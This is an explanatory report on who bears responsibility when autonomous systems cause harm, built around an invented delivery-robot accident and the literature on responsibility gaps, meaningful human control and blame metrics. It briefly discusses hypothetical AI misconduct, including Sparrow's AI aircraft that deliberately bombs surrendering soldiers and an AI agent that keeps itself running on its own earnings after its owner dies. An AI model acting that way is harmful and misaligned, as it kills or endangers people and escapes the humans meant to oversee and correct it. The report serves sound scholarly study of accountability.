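# Human responsibility for autonomous systems and the control of their operators

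## The people behind an autonomous system and the kinds of responsibility they bear

Human responsibility for autonomous systems concerns who answers for what a machine or program does when nobody directs it step by step. The people who might answer for it are those who make such systems, deploy them or supervise them. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers who write on the subject use both "operator" and "responsible" in several senses. Two people can therefore agree that the operator is responsible for an accident but mean different people and different consequences.

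An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses its own actions for a time without further human input. How autonomous it is depends on what people have delegated to it and for how long. Cruise control takes over only a car's speed, and the driver can cancel it at any moment. An AI agent, meaning a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, may decide every step of a job and work for hours before anyone looks at the result. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not specify how much must be delegated. Its definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machines designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy".

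Delegation is only part of what sets these systems apart from ordinary tools. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that systems built by machine learning reach their goals without explicit instructions for doing so. Their makers are therefore less sure what the systems will do than makers of conventional software are.

### A delivery robot and the people around it

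In an invented case, a robotics firm designs and sells a robot that carries groceries along pavements. A grocery company buys forty of them to make deliveries in a city. An employee in the company's office watches ten robots at a time on a screen and can stop any of them. A technician at the company, tired of the robots stopping for drifting plastic bags, makes their obstacle sensors less sensitive. A customer orders groceries and will unlock the robot's lid with a phone when it arrives. On its way to the customer, the robot fails to stop for a man kneeling to tie his shoe and breaks his wrist.

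The robotics firm is the maker because it designed, built and supplied the system. The grocery company is the operator because it put the robots to work and set their task. The employee at the screen is a supervisor, and the customer is a user, someone who benefits from the system without running it. The technician doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles. A technician employed by the operator has done a small part of the maker's work, since the robot now behaves differently from the one the maker sold. These roles describe what people do, and one firm can fill several of them. If the robotics firm had run its own delivery service, it would have been both maker and operator.

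"Operator" has several meanings. In engineering and accident investigation it often means the person at the controls. Porter and colleagues use it that way for someone who steers a crewless ship from a shore-based centre, but they also write of "public service operators", which are organisations. The EU AI Act uses the word more broadly still, to cover the provider (roughly, the maker), the product manufacturer, the deployer who uses the system under its own authority, the authorised representative, the importer and the distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the umbrella term lets legislators write common rules for everyone in the chain while keeping separate duties for each role. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the definition, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

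AI companies use "operator" in a sense of their own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes Anthropic from "operators", who build products on its platform, and from the users of those products. The grocery company would be an operator in this sense if it ran its customer chat on Claude, even if it owned no robots.

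So a contract clause that makes "the operator" liable for the broken wrist could mean the employee at the screen, the grocery company or, under the Act's definition, the robotics firm. In this report, "the operator" means the person or organisation that puts the system to work and sets its task, which the Act calls the deployer. The employee at the screen is a supervisor, whatever their job title. The customer is not a deployer under the Act either, because its definition of the term excludes personal, non-professional use.

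### What "responsible" can mean

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made up a story in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) to show how many things "responsible" can mean. Johnson reprints it in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night of his final voyage and was responsible for the shipwreck, though he held the winter storms responsible. He was rumoured to be insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. One court found him criminally responsible for negligence, and another held him legally responsible for the loss of life and property. He is still alive and is morally responsible for the deaths.

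The captain's duty to his passengers came with his post, and Hart called this role responsibility. He used "role" loosely. In a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, Karin Boxer recounts his example of two friends on a climbing trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, so each has a role responsibility. A soldier's duty to present arms on command is too brief and simple to count as one. The legal scholar Peter Cane argues that role responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power rather than on a person's physical or mental capacities. Cane's argument carries over fairly well to the grocery company, which can recall its whole fleet in an afternoon, while the employee can only press stop.

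People can also assign roles badly. Porter and colleagues propose that whoever assigns a responsibility should state it clearly, fit it to the context, make sure the person can carry it out and avoid conflicts with that person's other duties. For example, they say people cannot realistically take over a self-driving car instantly. An operator may also be unable to watch ten robots and stop any one of them in time.

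Causal responsibility is the broadest sense, and things such as storms can bear it as well as people. Porter and colleagues test for it by asking whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. For the broken wrist, one such set contains the technician's adjustment, the order that sent the robot out, the kneeling man and the employee's glance at another robot. Without the adjustment, the robot would have stopped, so the adjustment is a cause. By the same test, the man's kneeling is a cause, though nobody would blame him for it. The robot is also causally responsible, but in Porter and colleagues' scheme it can have tasks and no moral or legal duties, because no legal system recognises it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently.

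Porter and colleagues note that NHS England advises people who examine patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because it is so strongly associated with blame. They answer that causing a harm is never enough on its own for liability or moral responsibility, so investigators can trace causes without accusing anyone.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. In common-law countries, the injured man would usually claim negligence. He would have to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his injury, and that the injury fell within the scope of the duty. Whether a person can be liable for something they did not cause is less clear. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, while Johnson allows strict liability without it. Johnson's example is a company that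 pays for a defect in its product despite having taken every precaution. But the company did make the product, so this is liability without fault rather than without causation. Vicarious liability, which Porter and colleagues mention but leave out of their scheme, is a better example. It makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, so the grocery company could owe the man compensation for the technician's carelessness even if its managers had not been careless.

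Moral responsibility takes more to establish, and Porter and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. An outcome is attributable to a person who caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. The person deserves blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people expect of one another. Suppose the employee at the screen had half a second to react. Failing to press the button was one of the causes, and pressing it was part of the job, but the employee could hardly have done otherwise. The outcome is easier to attribute to the technician, because anyone who makes an obstacle sensor less sensitive can foresee a collision. Hart described one more sense of responsibility, the mental capacity to understand and control one's conduct. The captain's doctors vouched for his capacity, and the adults in the robot case presumably have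 it too.

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The grocery company might have to explain the collision to the city council long before a court decides who pays, and it might give a full account and turn out to owe nothing. Usage varies here too, and Porter and colleagues use "morally accountable" to mean deserving blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a paper on civilian harm and human-AI military teams, draws on the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI of July 2023, which lists causal, moral, legal and role responsibility and adds a fifth kind, the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. The Declaration also treats responsibility as a relation, so one must ask whom a person is responsible to. This question is useful for the delivery robot because the grocery company has a contract with its customer, while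 the man with the broken wrist never agreed to anything.

### The Principles of Robotics

An early attempt to write down such responsibilities came from Britain. In September 2010 two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The resulting rules went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues later prepared them for formal publication in *Principles of Robotics* (2016), and the rules appeared in a journal in 2017.

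In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the organisers feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Nobody had asked the academics for a document, but they wrote the principles because they wanted something to show for their time. Bryson knew of no author who was entirely happy with the result.

The group began from the three laws of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. It rejected them because they address robots as if robots were people. Its own five rules are for the humans who design, sell and use the machines:

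1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and designers should not use an illusion of feeling or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
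5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The commentary on the rules covers operators and users more fully than the rules themselves do. In discussing the first rule, Boden and colleagues concede that a creative user could probably use any robot for violence, if only as a blunt instrument. They compare robots to knives and guns, which most societies control without banning. The rule therefore restricts designers and leaves violent users to be dealt with under other laws.

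Under the second rule, they divide the work of foreseeing problems. Designers sometimes have to think ahead, because a robot may learn and change its behaviour, but users may also make robots do things that no designer foresaw. Sometimes the owner has to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot to play with a child. If a robot does break the law, they insist, the legal and moral responsibility always lies with one or more human beings. That claim is too strong, given the distinctions above. Somebody may well be liable for every broken wrist, but if everyone concerned took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the accident, nobody is to blame for it.

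The group's discussion of the fifth rule is more practical. It accepts that designer and user may share fault when a robot malfunctions through a mixture of design problems and user modifications, which fits the technician's adjustment fairly well. The group thinks existing legal rules can divide the liability, perhaps with some clarification or compulsory insurance. An injured person first needs to know who is responsible. The group therefore preferred to treat robots like cars, whose keepers are recorded in a public register in Britain, rather than like cats, whose owners don't have to register. The register might cover every robot or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as one that roams outdoors. Bryson gives the example of an empty car that has crashed into a house. Its owner can be traced through the number plate, and the same should be possible for a robot. Similar registers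 now exist for some machines, including drones.

Critics have questioned the rules' foundations as well as their details. *Robots are not just tools* (2017) objects that the rules too readily assume people already know the limits of future robots. *Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* finds that they don't clearly define a robot, and judges them better suited to present technology than to what may come later. Two other objections bear more directly on who is responsible for what.

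*Legal vs. ethical obligations* (Müller, 2017) objects that the rules mix duties people already have in law with new ethical demands. A reader may take a rule for optional advice when breaking it already risks punishment. The second rule's phrase "as far as is practicable" makes this worse, since nobody may obey the law only as far as is practicable. The mixture also obscures what the rules ask for beyond existing law. Müller also doubts that a single person is ever responsible for a robot, because the user, seller and manufacturer have responsibilities at the same time and the manufacturer is usually a company. This last objection applies more to the fifth rule's wording than to its substance, since the commentary allows for shared fault. The objection about mixing law and ethics is harder to answer, even though the rules were offered to prompt debate and not as hard-and-fast law.

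Bryson holds that responsibility for robots is the same as responsibility for other manufactured goods, so existing law should be adequate, and Müller largely agrees about liability. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, is less sure. If humans are responsible and robots are not, then every time a robot replaces a person, that person's responsibilities either pass to somebody else or get overlooked. Boddington imagines a hospital robot that helps frail patients to drink without ever spilling or scalding anyone. But patients who drink more may wet the bed more often, staff may respond with catheters, and some patients may leave hospital with an incontinence that rarely goes away. Others may fall on the way to the toilet at night. The robot has done its task perfectly, and it is unclear whether the designer or the ward should have foreseen these harms. The example shows why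 Boddington thinks that naming a single responsible person may be unrealistic.

The same thing happens with the delivery robot on the pavement. A human courier would have walked round the kneeling man, or been personally responsible for knocking him over. With the robot, the job of looking out for him is split between the maker who provided the obstacle detection, the technician who chose the setting and an employee watching ten robots. The grocery company may never have decided how much of that job each of them has.

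## How far a person can be responsible for what a machine does

Suppose instead that the technician never touches the delivery robot's sensors. The robot learns on its rounds that low shapes on the pavement are nearly always litter, so it stops braking for them and runs into the kneeling man. The collision still breaks his wrist, but nobody has made a careless adjustment. Some philosophers hold that nobody deserves the blame in a case like this, and they call the result a responsibility gap.

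### The responsibility gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who became a philosopher. In The Irish Times (2023) John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, calls Matthias's 2004 paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but much of the later debate starts from it.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The maker's operating manual sets out what a machine will do in normal use. An operator who knows this can decide what happens, and accepts responsibility for the results by starting the machine. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the maker is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. People who burn down their own houses with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

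A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement, because nobody can write an accurate manual for it. With one step about the machine itself that Matthias leaves mostly unstated, the argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew enough about what might happen and had enough control over it.
2. When a machine learns in use, its maker and its operator can neither predict nor control some of what it does.
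3. So neither of them deserves blame for those actions.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
5. So when one of those actions does harm, nobody deserves the blame.

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, trace the link between blame, knowledge and control to Aristotle, and add that negligent ignorance is no excuse. Few writers want to blame the machine. Lauwaert and Oimann argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that it makes no sense to hold something responsible if people's reactions cannot affect it, and they think this is true of every present machine. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much knowledge and control makers and operators lose when a machine learns.

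One of Matthias's clearest examples is a program that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. It has to keep learning because traffic changes, for instance when one floor hosts a week-long conference. It learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Nobody in the building could have supervised the program either, since it handles too many variables too quickly.

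Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. A legislature can make the lift's maker pay even if it could not have foreseen the wait, as strict liability already does for defective products. The argument is therefore about blame rather than compensation. Accidents that are nobody's fault are also not new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the cost. Matthias worries that such cases will multiply as people come to depend on learning machines.

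In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they don't justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge.

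Sparrow considers blaming the designers, the commander and the machine, and rejects all three. Simpson and Müller (2016) summarise his reasons in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. The designers set out to build something whose conduct they could not specify in advance. The commander gave an order and is not responsible when a subordinate departs from it. Nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer, and a machine complex enough to suffer would probably be a moral agent. Its life would then have moral value, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would gain nothing morally.

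Sparrow adds the premise that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it. He argues that armies owe their enemies at least this much, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible, and concludes that armies should not use them. Matthias instead thinks that modern societies cannot do without learning machines and must find some way to deal with the responsibility gap.

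Sparrow also assumes a more independent machine than Matthias does. The aircraft in his example acts on goals and reasons of its own, and he says that existing fire-and-forget missiles raise no new ethical problem. He concedes that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the difficulty for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as the pace of battle increases.

### Many hands, and gaps in specification and law

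Sometimes people are to blame, but investigators can't work out who they are or how much blame each deserves. Writers on technology call this the problem of many hands when a large number of people have contributed to a harm. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member whose job was to close the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and the designers had not fitted lights to warn the captain. Several people were morally responsible for the deaths, though it was difficult to settle how much blame each deserved. The case therefore differs from a true responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible.

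Many apparent gaps may turn out to be cases of many hands. In the new version of the delivery accident, someone at the robotics firm decided to let the robot go on learning on public pavements, and someone at the grocery company decided that one employee could watch ten robots. Investigators who looked only at the last few seconds before the accident would miss both decisions.

Burton and colleagues connect the responsibility gap to two others. One is the semantic gap, the difference between what people want a system to do and what its makers manage to write down in the specification. A self-driving car should obey traffic law, for example, but most people would also want it to cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle, as a human driver would. Makers can't list every such exception in advance. They can train the car on examples instead, but they then have to show that it has learned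 the right thing. Even a system that has stopped learning can surprise its maker. An image classifier might give an 83 per cent probability that part of a picture shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to the human eye, it might give 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign.

The other is a liability gap, in which an injured person bears a loss that somebody else ought to pay for. If a human courier had carelessly knocked over the kneeling man, the grocery company would have been vicariously liable under English law. A robot cannot commit a legal wrong, so the company has nothing to be vicariously liable for. As Burton and colleagues describe the law in 2019, the man would have to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the robot, or else sue the maker, who has a defence if the defect arose after delivery.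 By replacing couriers with robots, the company would have reduced its own liability and left people like him to bear more of the loss.

Burton and colleagues find the same causes behind all three gaps. The surroundings are too varied to describe completely, the systems are too complex to predict, and people are handing over more of the decisions. The remedies differ, though, because Parliament could close the liability gap by changing a rule but could not make someone deserve blame that way.

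### Someone chose to deploy it

Lauwaert and Oimann think that lack of control is a poor excuse. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure and could not have known that a seizure would come within minutes. But the driver knew that one might, weighed the risk and chose to drive. They argue that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car, is in the same position. These users don't know when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen.

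Simpson and Müller argue against Sparrow using the example of child soldiers. A child may be nearly competent to handle a weapon, as Sparrow's robot is nearly a full moral agent, but this does not excuse the adults who armed the child. Similarly, someone who gives a learner the car keys and doesn't go along is negligent, however close the learner is to passing the test.

Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote. He grants that a maker can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, for example that 97 per cent of lifts will run within 1 per cent of their best performance. But he says such a figure doesn't help to settle responsibility, because it can't rule out a particular error. The two sides therefore disagree about what a person has to foresee. Matthias requires something close to the particular act, while Lauwaert and Oimann require only the kind of harm. Everyday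 practice supports Lauwaert and Oimann, since people blame drunk drivers who had no idea whom they would hit.

Lauwaert and Oimann acknowledge that this reply does not remove every gap. If nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, there may be nobody to blame. Boddington describes a hospital robot that helps patients drink so effectively that some become incontinent. This may be a better candidate for a real gap than a robot bomber, because everyone knows that bombers can kill the wrong people.

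A person can also take a risk responsibly. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be once people have weighed its cost, its value and who bears its risks. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete of a bridge is responsible if it collapses, and so is the driver of a seven-ton truck who ignores a five-ton limit. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years brings the bridge down, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the money needed to build it to withstand that flood could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call this a blameworthiness gap and think there will be one for killer robots too. They say public authorities have a duty to set the tolerance level and test new systems against it, which moves some of the responsibility from people on the battlefield to regulators.

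### Accepting responsibility in advance

Even if nobody is to blame for what a machine does, someone could agree beforehand to answer for it. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's view that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do.

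This would give the relatives of the dead someone to question, but it may not give them someone to blame. A general who signs for a robot has not bombed the prisoners, just as a guarantor who repays a friend's loan has not borrowed the money. The general may deserve blame for signing recklessly, but that blame is for the decision to deploy, and the signature adds little to it. The condition about high standing is also important, because without it a company could ask its most junior supervisor to sign. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, relies on the existing military chain of command instead of on a volunteer.

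*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it causes harm, a search for the responsible person may fail. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owners are out of reach, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could similarly take an agent's money or halt its software. That might compensate a victim, which would close part of the liability gap, but it would not settle who is to blame. Whoever built an agent that could outlive its owner made a choice, even if they are no longer around to answer for it.

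### Meaningful human control

Good design might prevent gaps in responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), using two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, people must be able to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

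The robot that learned to ignore low shapes fails the tracking condition. The grocery company wants fast deliveries, but presumably not if they break people's wrists, and the robot responded only to the time it saved. If nobody at either company understood what further learning might do to its braking, it fails the tracing condition as well. A well-designed robot could meet both conditions while it makes its rounds unwatched. Having an employee approve every move would not be enough to meet either condition if the employee understood none of the moves.

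Makers already partly meet these conditions, mostly by restricting what their systems may do. Burton and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that operate only within a virtual boundary, in parts of a city that have been mapped in great detail. They also recommend reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy. Engineers, lawyers and people with experience of the setting would judge difficult cases in simulation, such as whether a car should exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. They would compare those judgements with their general principles and with what is technically possible, and revise one or the other until they fit. This gives designers more knowledge and control, which strengthens the case for holding them responsible, but it doesn't help with what happens after they hand the system over.

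Keeping a human in charge of the final decision can achieve less than it seems to. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a program that advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 measurements to sort each patient into one of 750 states, and ignores the patient's history and anything not entered in the electronic record. The doctor decides whether to follow its advice. Doctors who always work out their own answer first get little use from the program. A busy doctor may come to accept whatever it recommends, in which case the program is in effect making the decision.

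The two conditions are more useful to designers than to someone assigning blame after an accident. They don't specify how much a person must understand, or whose reasons count when the maker and the operator want different things. The definition also doesn't identify who is to blame if a system fails the tracing condition. But people who knowingly release a system that nobody understands have already done something blameworthy.

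### Measuring a person's share

Computer scientists and engineers have tried to quantify causal responsibility. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

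Suppose the grocery company's system sends out a robot when any one of three employees approves, and all three do. Two of them would have to change their minds before the third one's approval mattered, so each employee's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the system requires all three approvals, each employee's degree of responsibility is 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, unlike the percentages of fault that a jury sets.

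Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what people knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because as far as each knew, that was the chance that their own shot would kill.

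Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that a measure of this kind looks back at one known set of actions. A designer needs to know how much a human will contribute on average, over many future cases with uncertain outcomes. Their own measure, ResQu, uses information theory. In the simple case where a machine classifies something and a human then chooses an action, it is:

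responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

X is the human's action and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible results, where p is the probability of each result. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the human's action once the machine's classification is known, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. The score is 0 if the classification fully determines the human's action, and 1 if the action does not depend on the classification.

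*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has thirty milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty, and flushing it ruins the milk. By the factory's figures, there are roughly 3,900 true alerts for each false one.

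Operators estimated that their own judgment of whether a container was empty would be right nine times out of ten. The sensors are far more accurate. Even when an operator thinks that an alert is false, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the container is empty. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and leaving the control room to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. For an operator who doubts an alert, the expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for flushing, so operators should obey every alert.

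To see why this gives a score of zero, suppose the signal reads "empty" in one case out of five, and the operator flushes in exactly those cases. H(Y) is then 0.2 × log₂(5) + 0.8 × log₂(1.25), or 0.722 bits. H(X) is also 0.722 because the operator's actions follow the same pattern, and H(X,Y) is 0.722 because each can be inferred from the other. The score is (0.722 − 0.722) ÷ 0.722 = 0. If the operator ignored one "empty" signal in four at random, H(X) would be 0.610 and H(X,Y) would be 0.884, for a score of about 27 per cent.

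An operator who ignored the alerts and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. The score therefore measures how far a person's actions depart from the machine's output, whether or not the departures do any good. Douer and Meyer avoid this result in their theoretical scores by assuming a rational human who knows how accurate the machine is. They also assume that the system stays statistically stable, so the measure is poorly suited to the learning machines that worried Matthias. The formula doesn't include the machine's maker, and an operator's score of zero doesn't settle whether the responsibility belongs to the maker, the employer or nobody.

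Despite these limits, the measure supports Douer and Meyer's warning that a human may have full authority to override a machine and still make almost no difference to what happens. Policies that only require a human in the loop, including those on weapons, can therefore provide less human control than they appear to.

People are less rational than the theory assumes. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested 60 students on a simulated factory inspection. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from an aid that showed a red or green signal. Half did an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate aid and 100 with a less accurate one, and the first 50 trials with each aid were mainly for practice. Douer and Meyer then compared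 each group's actual score with the theoretical one.

| Student's own ability | Aid | Theoretical responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The theory did fairly well except when students who were poor judges had an accurate aid. These students trusted themselves too much and told good items from bad less accurately than the aid did alone, so they would have done better by always following it. More human involvement meant worse decisions in this case, which is a reason to doubt that a high score is a sign of meaningful control.

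### Whom people blame

Douer and colleagues also asked an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the finance chief at the cheese factory to judge a control-room operator in three invented incidents. In one, on a busy morning, the operator obeyed a false alert about a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The supervisor was out of the room, and about 2,000 litres of milk were lost. The real operator thought the invented one had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The real shift supervisor held the invented operator fully responsible, and the other three largely agreed.

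When the loss was smaller and the false alert more plausible, the shift supervisor and the two managers held the operator only partly responsible, though the production worker still assigned the operator all of the responsibility. In the last incident, the operator doubted an alert and went to check. The container was empty after all, and production started fifteen minutes late. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay, so an operator at this factory can evidently be blamed whether or not they trust the machine.

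Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how managers in general think. The managers argued that the operator should have consulted the supervisor, an option that the researchers' calculation leaves out. This argument is weak because only one alert in about 3,900 is false. Calling the supervisor would save an average of about 1.3 shekels per alert, so calling every time would hardly be worth the trouble. The call seems an obvious precaution only to someone who already knows which alert was false.

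The researchers compare the managers' judgements to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. The experiment with students gives this comparison less support, because students rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own once Douer and Meyer had adjusted the ratings to a common scale. However, the adjustment may have hidden a general tendency to rate other people higher, and the two sets of questions were worded differently, so the result is inconclusive.

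In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about invented accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to step in. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warn that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, so leaving safety standards to juries could fail to regulate such cars properly. These were reactions to short written stories, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence may judge differently.

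### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the cheese-factory operator's a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

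One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude and at night. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft hit the water a few minutes later.

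The pilots did make serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion concentrated on them. Elish draws attention to how the pilots came to be in that position. Years of reliable automation had given them little practice in flying by hand in such conditions, and the automation then handed control back just when the instruments had become unreliable. The stall warning made things worse because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The pilots formally had control of the aircraft but lacked much of the knowledge and preparation they needed to use it effectively.

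Douer and Meyer note that designers often keep a human in the loop to deal with unforeseen events, even if the human has little chance of coping with them. This makes a responsibility gap less likely to appear in practice, because there is always somebody to blame. It also gives companies a reason to employ someone who can't effectively supervise the system.

Where a human works close to the machine, blaming the wrong person seems a greater danger than assigning too little blame. The evidence for this is modest. It comes from five people at a factory, reactions to invented accidents, and cases that Elish chose to illustrate her idea. But the case for a responsibility gap rests mainly on thought experiments, and someone can usually be blamed for deciding to deploy the machine.

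A responsibility gap may also do less damage than Sparrow fears. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that people assign blame partly to prevent the harm from happening again and partly to affirm the victim's worth. An engineer can often prevent a repetition by correcting the machine, and a community can honour the dead in other ways, such as a funeral. They don't claim that this is always enough, and a bereaved family may reasonably want more than a corrected machine. Blaming an operator for a design fault, by contrast, is unjust to the operator and may leave the fault in the machine, because everyone believes they have found the cause.

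The two dangers can occur together. When people put most of the blame on a driver or a control-room worker, the company that designed the system may get less blame than it deserves. Nearly twenty years after his paper, Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

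## Intended use and foreseeable misuse as dividing lines

After an accident with the delivery robot, the robotics firm and the grocery company will probably argue first about what the robot was for. If the company used it as the firm had designed and described it to be used, the firm is mainly responsible for explaining the accident. If the company used it differently, much depends on whether the firm could have foreseen that use.

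### How a maker fixes the intended use

Engineers at the robotics firm begin by specifying the robot's task and surroundings. For example, it might carry up to twenty kilograms of groceries at walking pace along dry pavements, with one supervisor for every ten robots. They then do a hazard analysis, listing what could hurt somebody at each stage of the robot's life, from unpacking to repair, and estimating how likely and how serious each injury is. The analysis often changes the specification. If the engineers find the robot can't brake on ice, they may limit it to temperatures above freezing. Technical writers put the limits into the instructions, and the sales department describes the robot to buyers.

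The EU AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. If the firm's manual rules out use on ice but its brochure shows the robot crossing a snowy street, the firm will struggle to call winter deliveries misuse.

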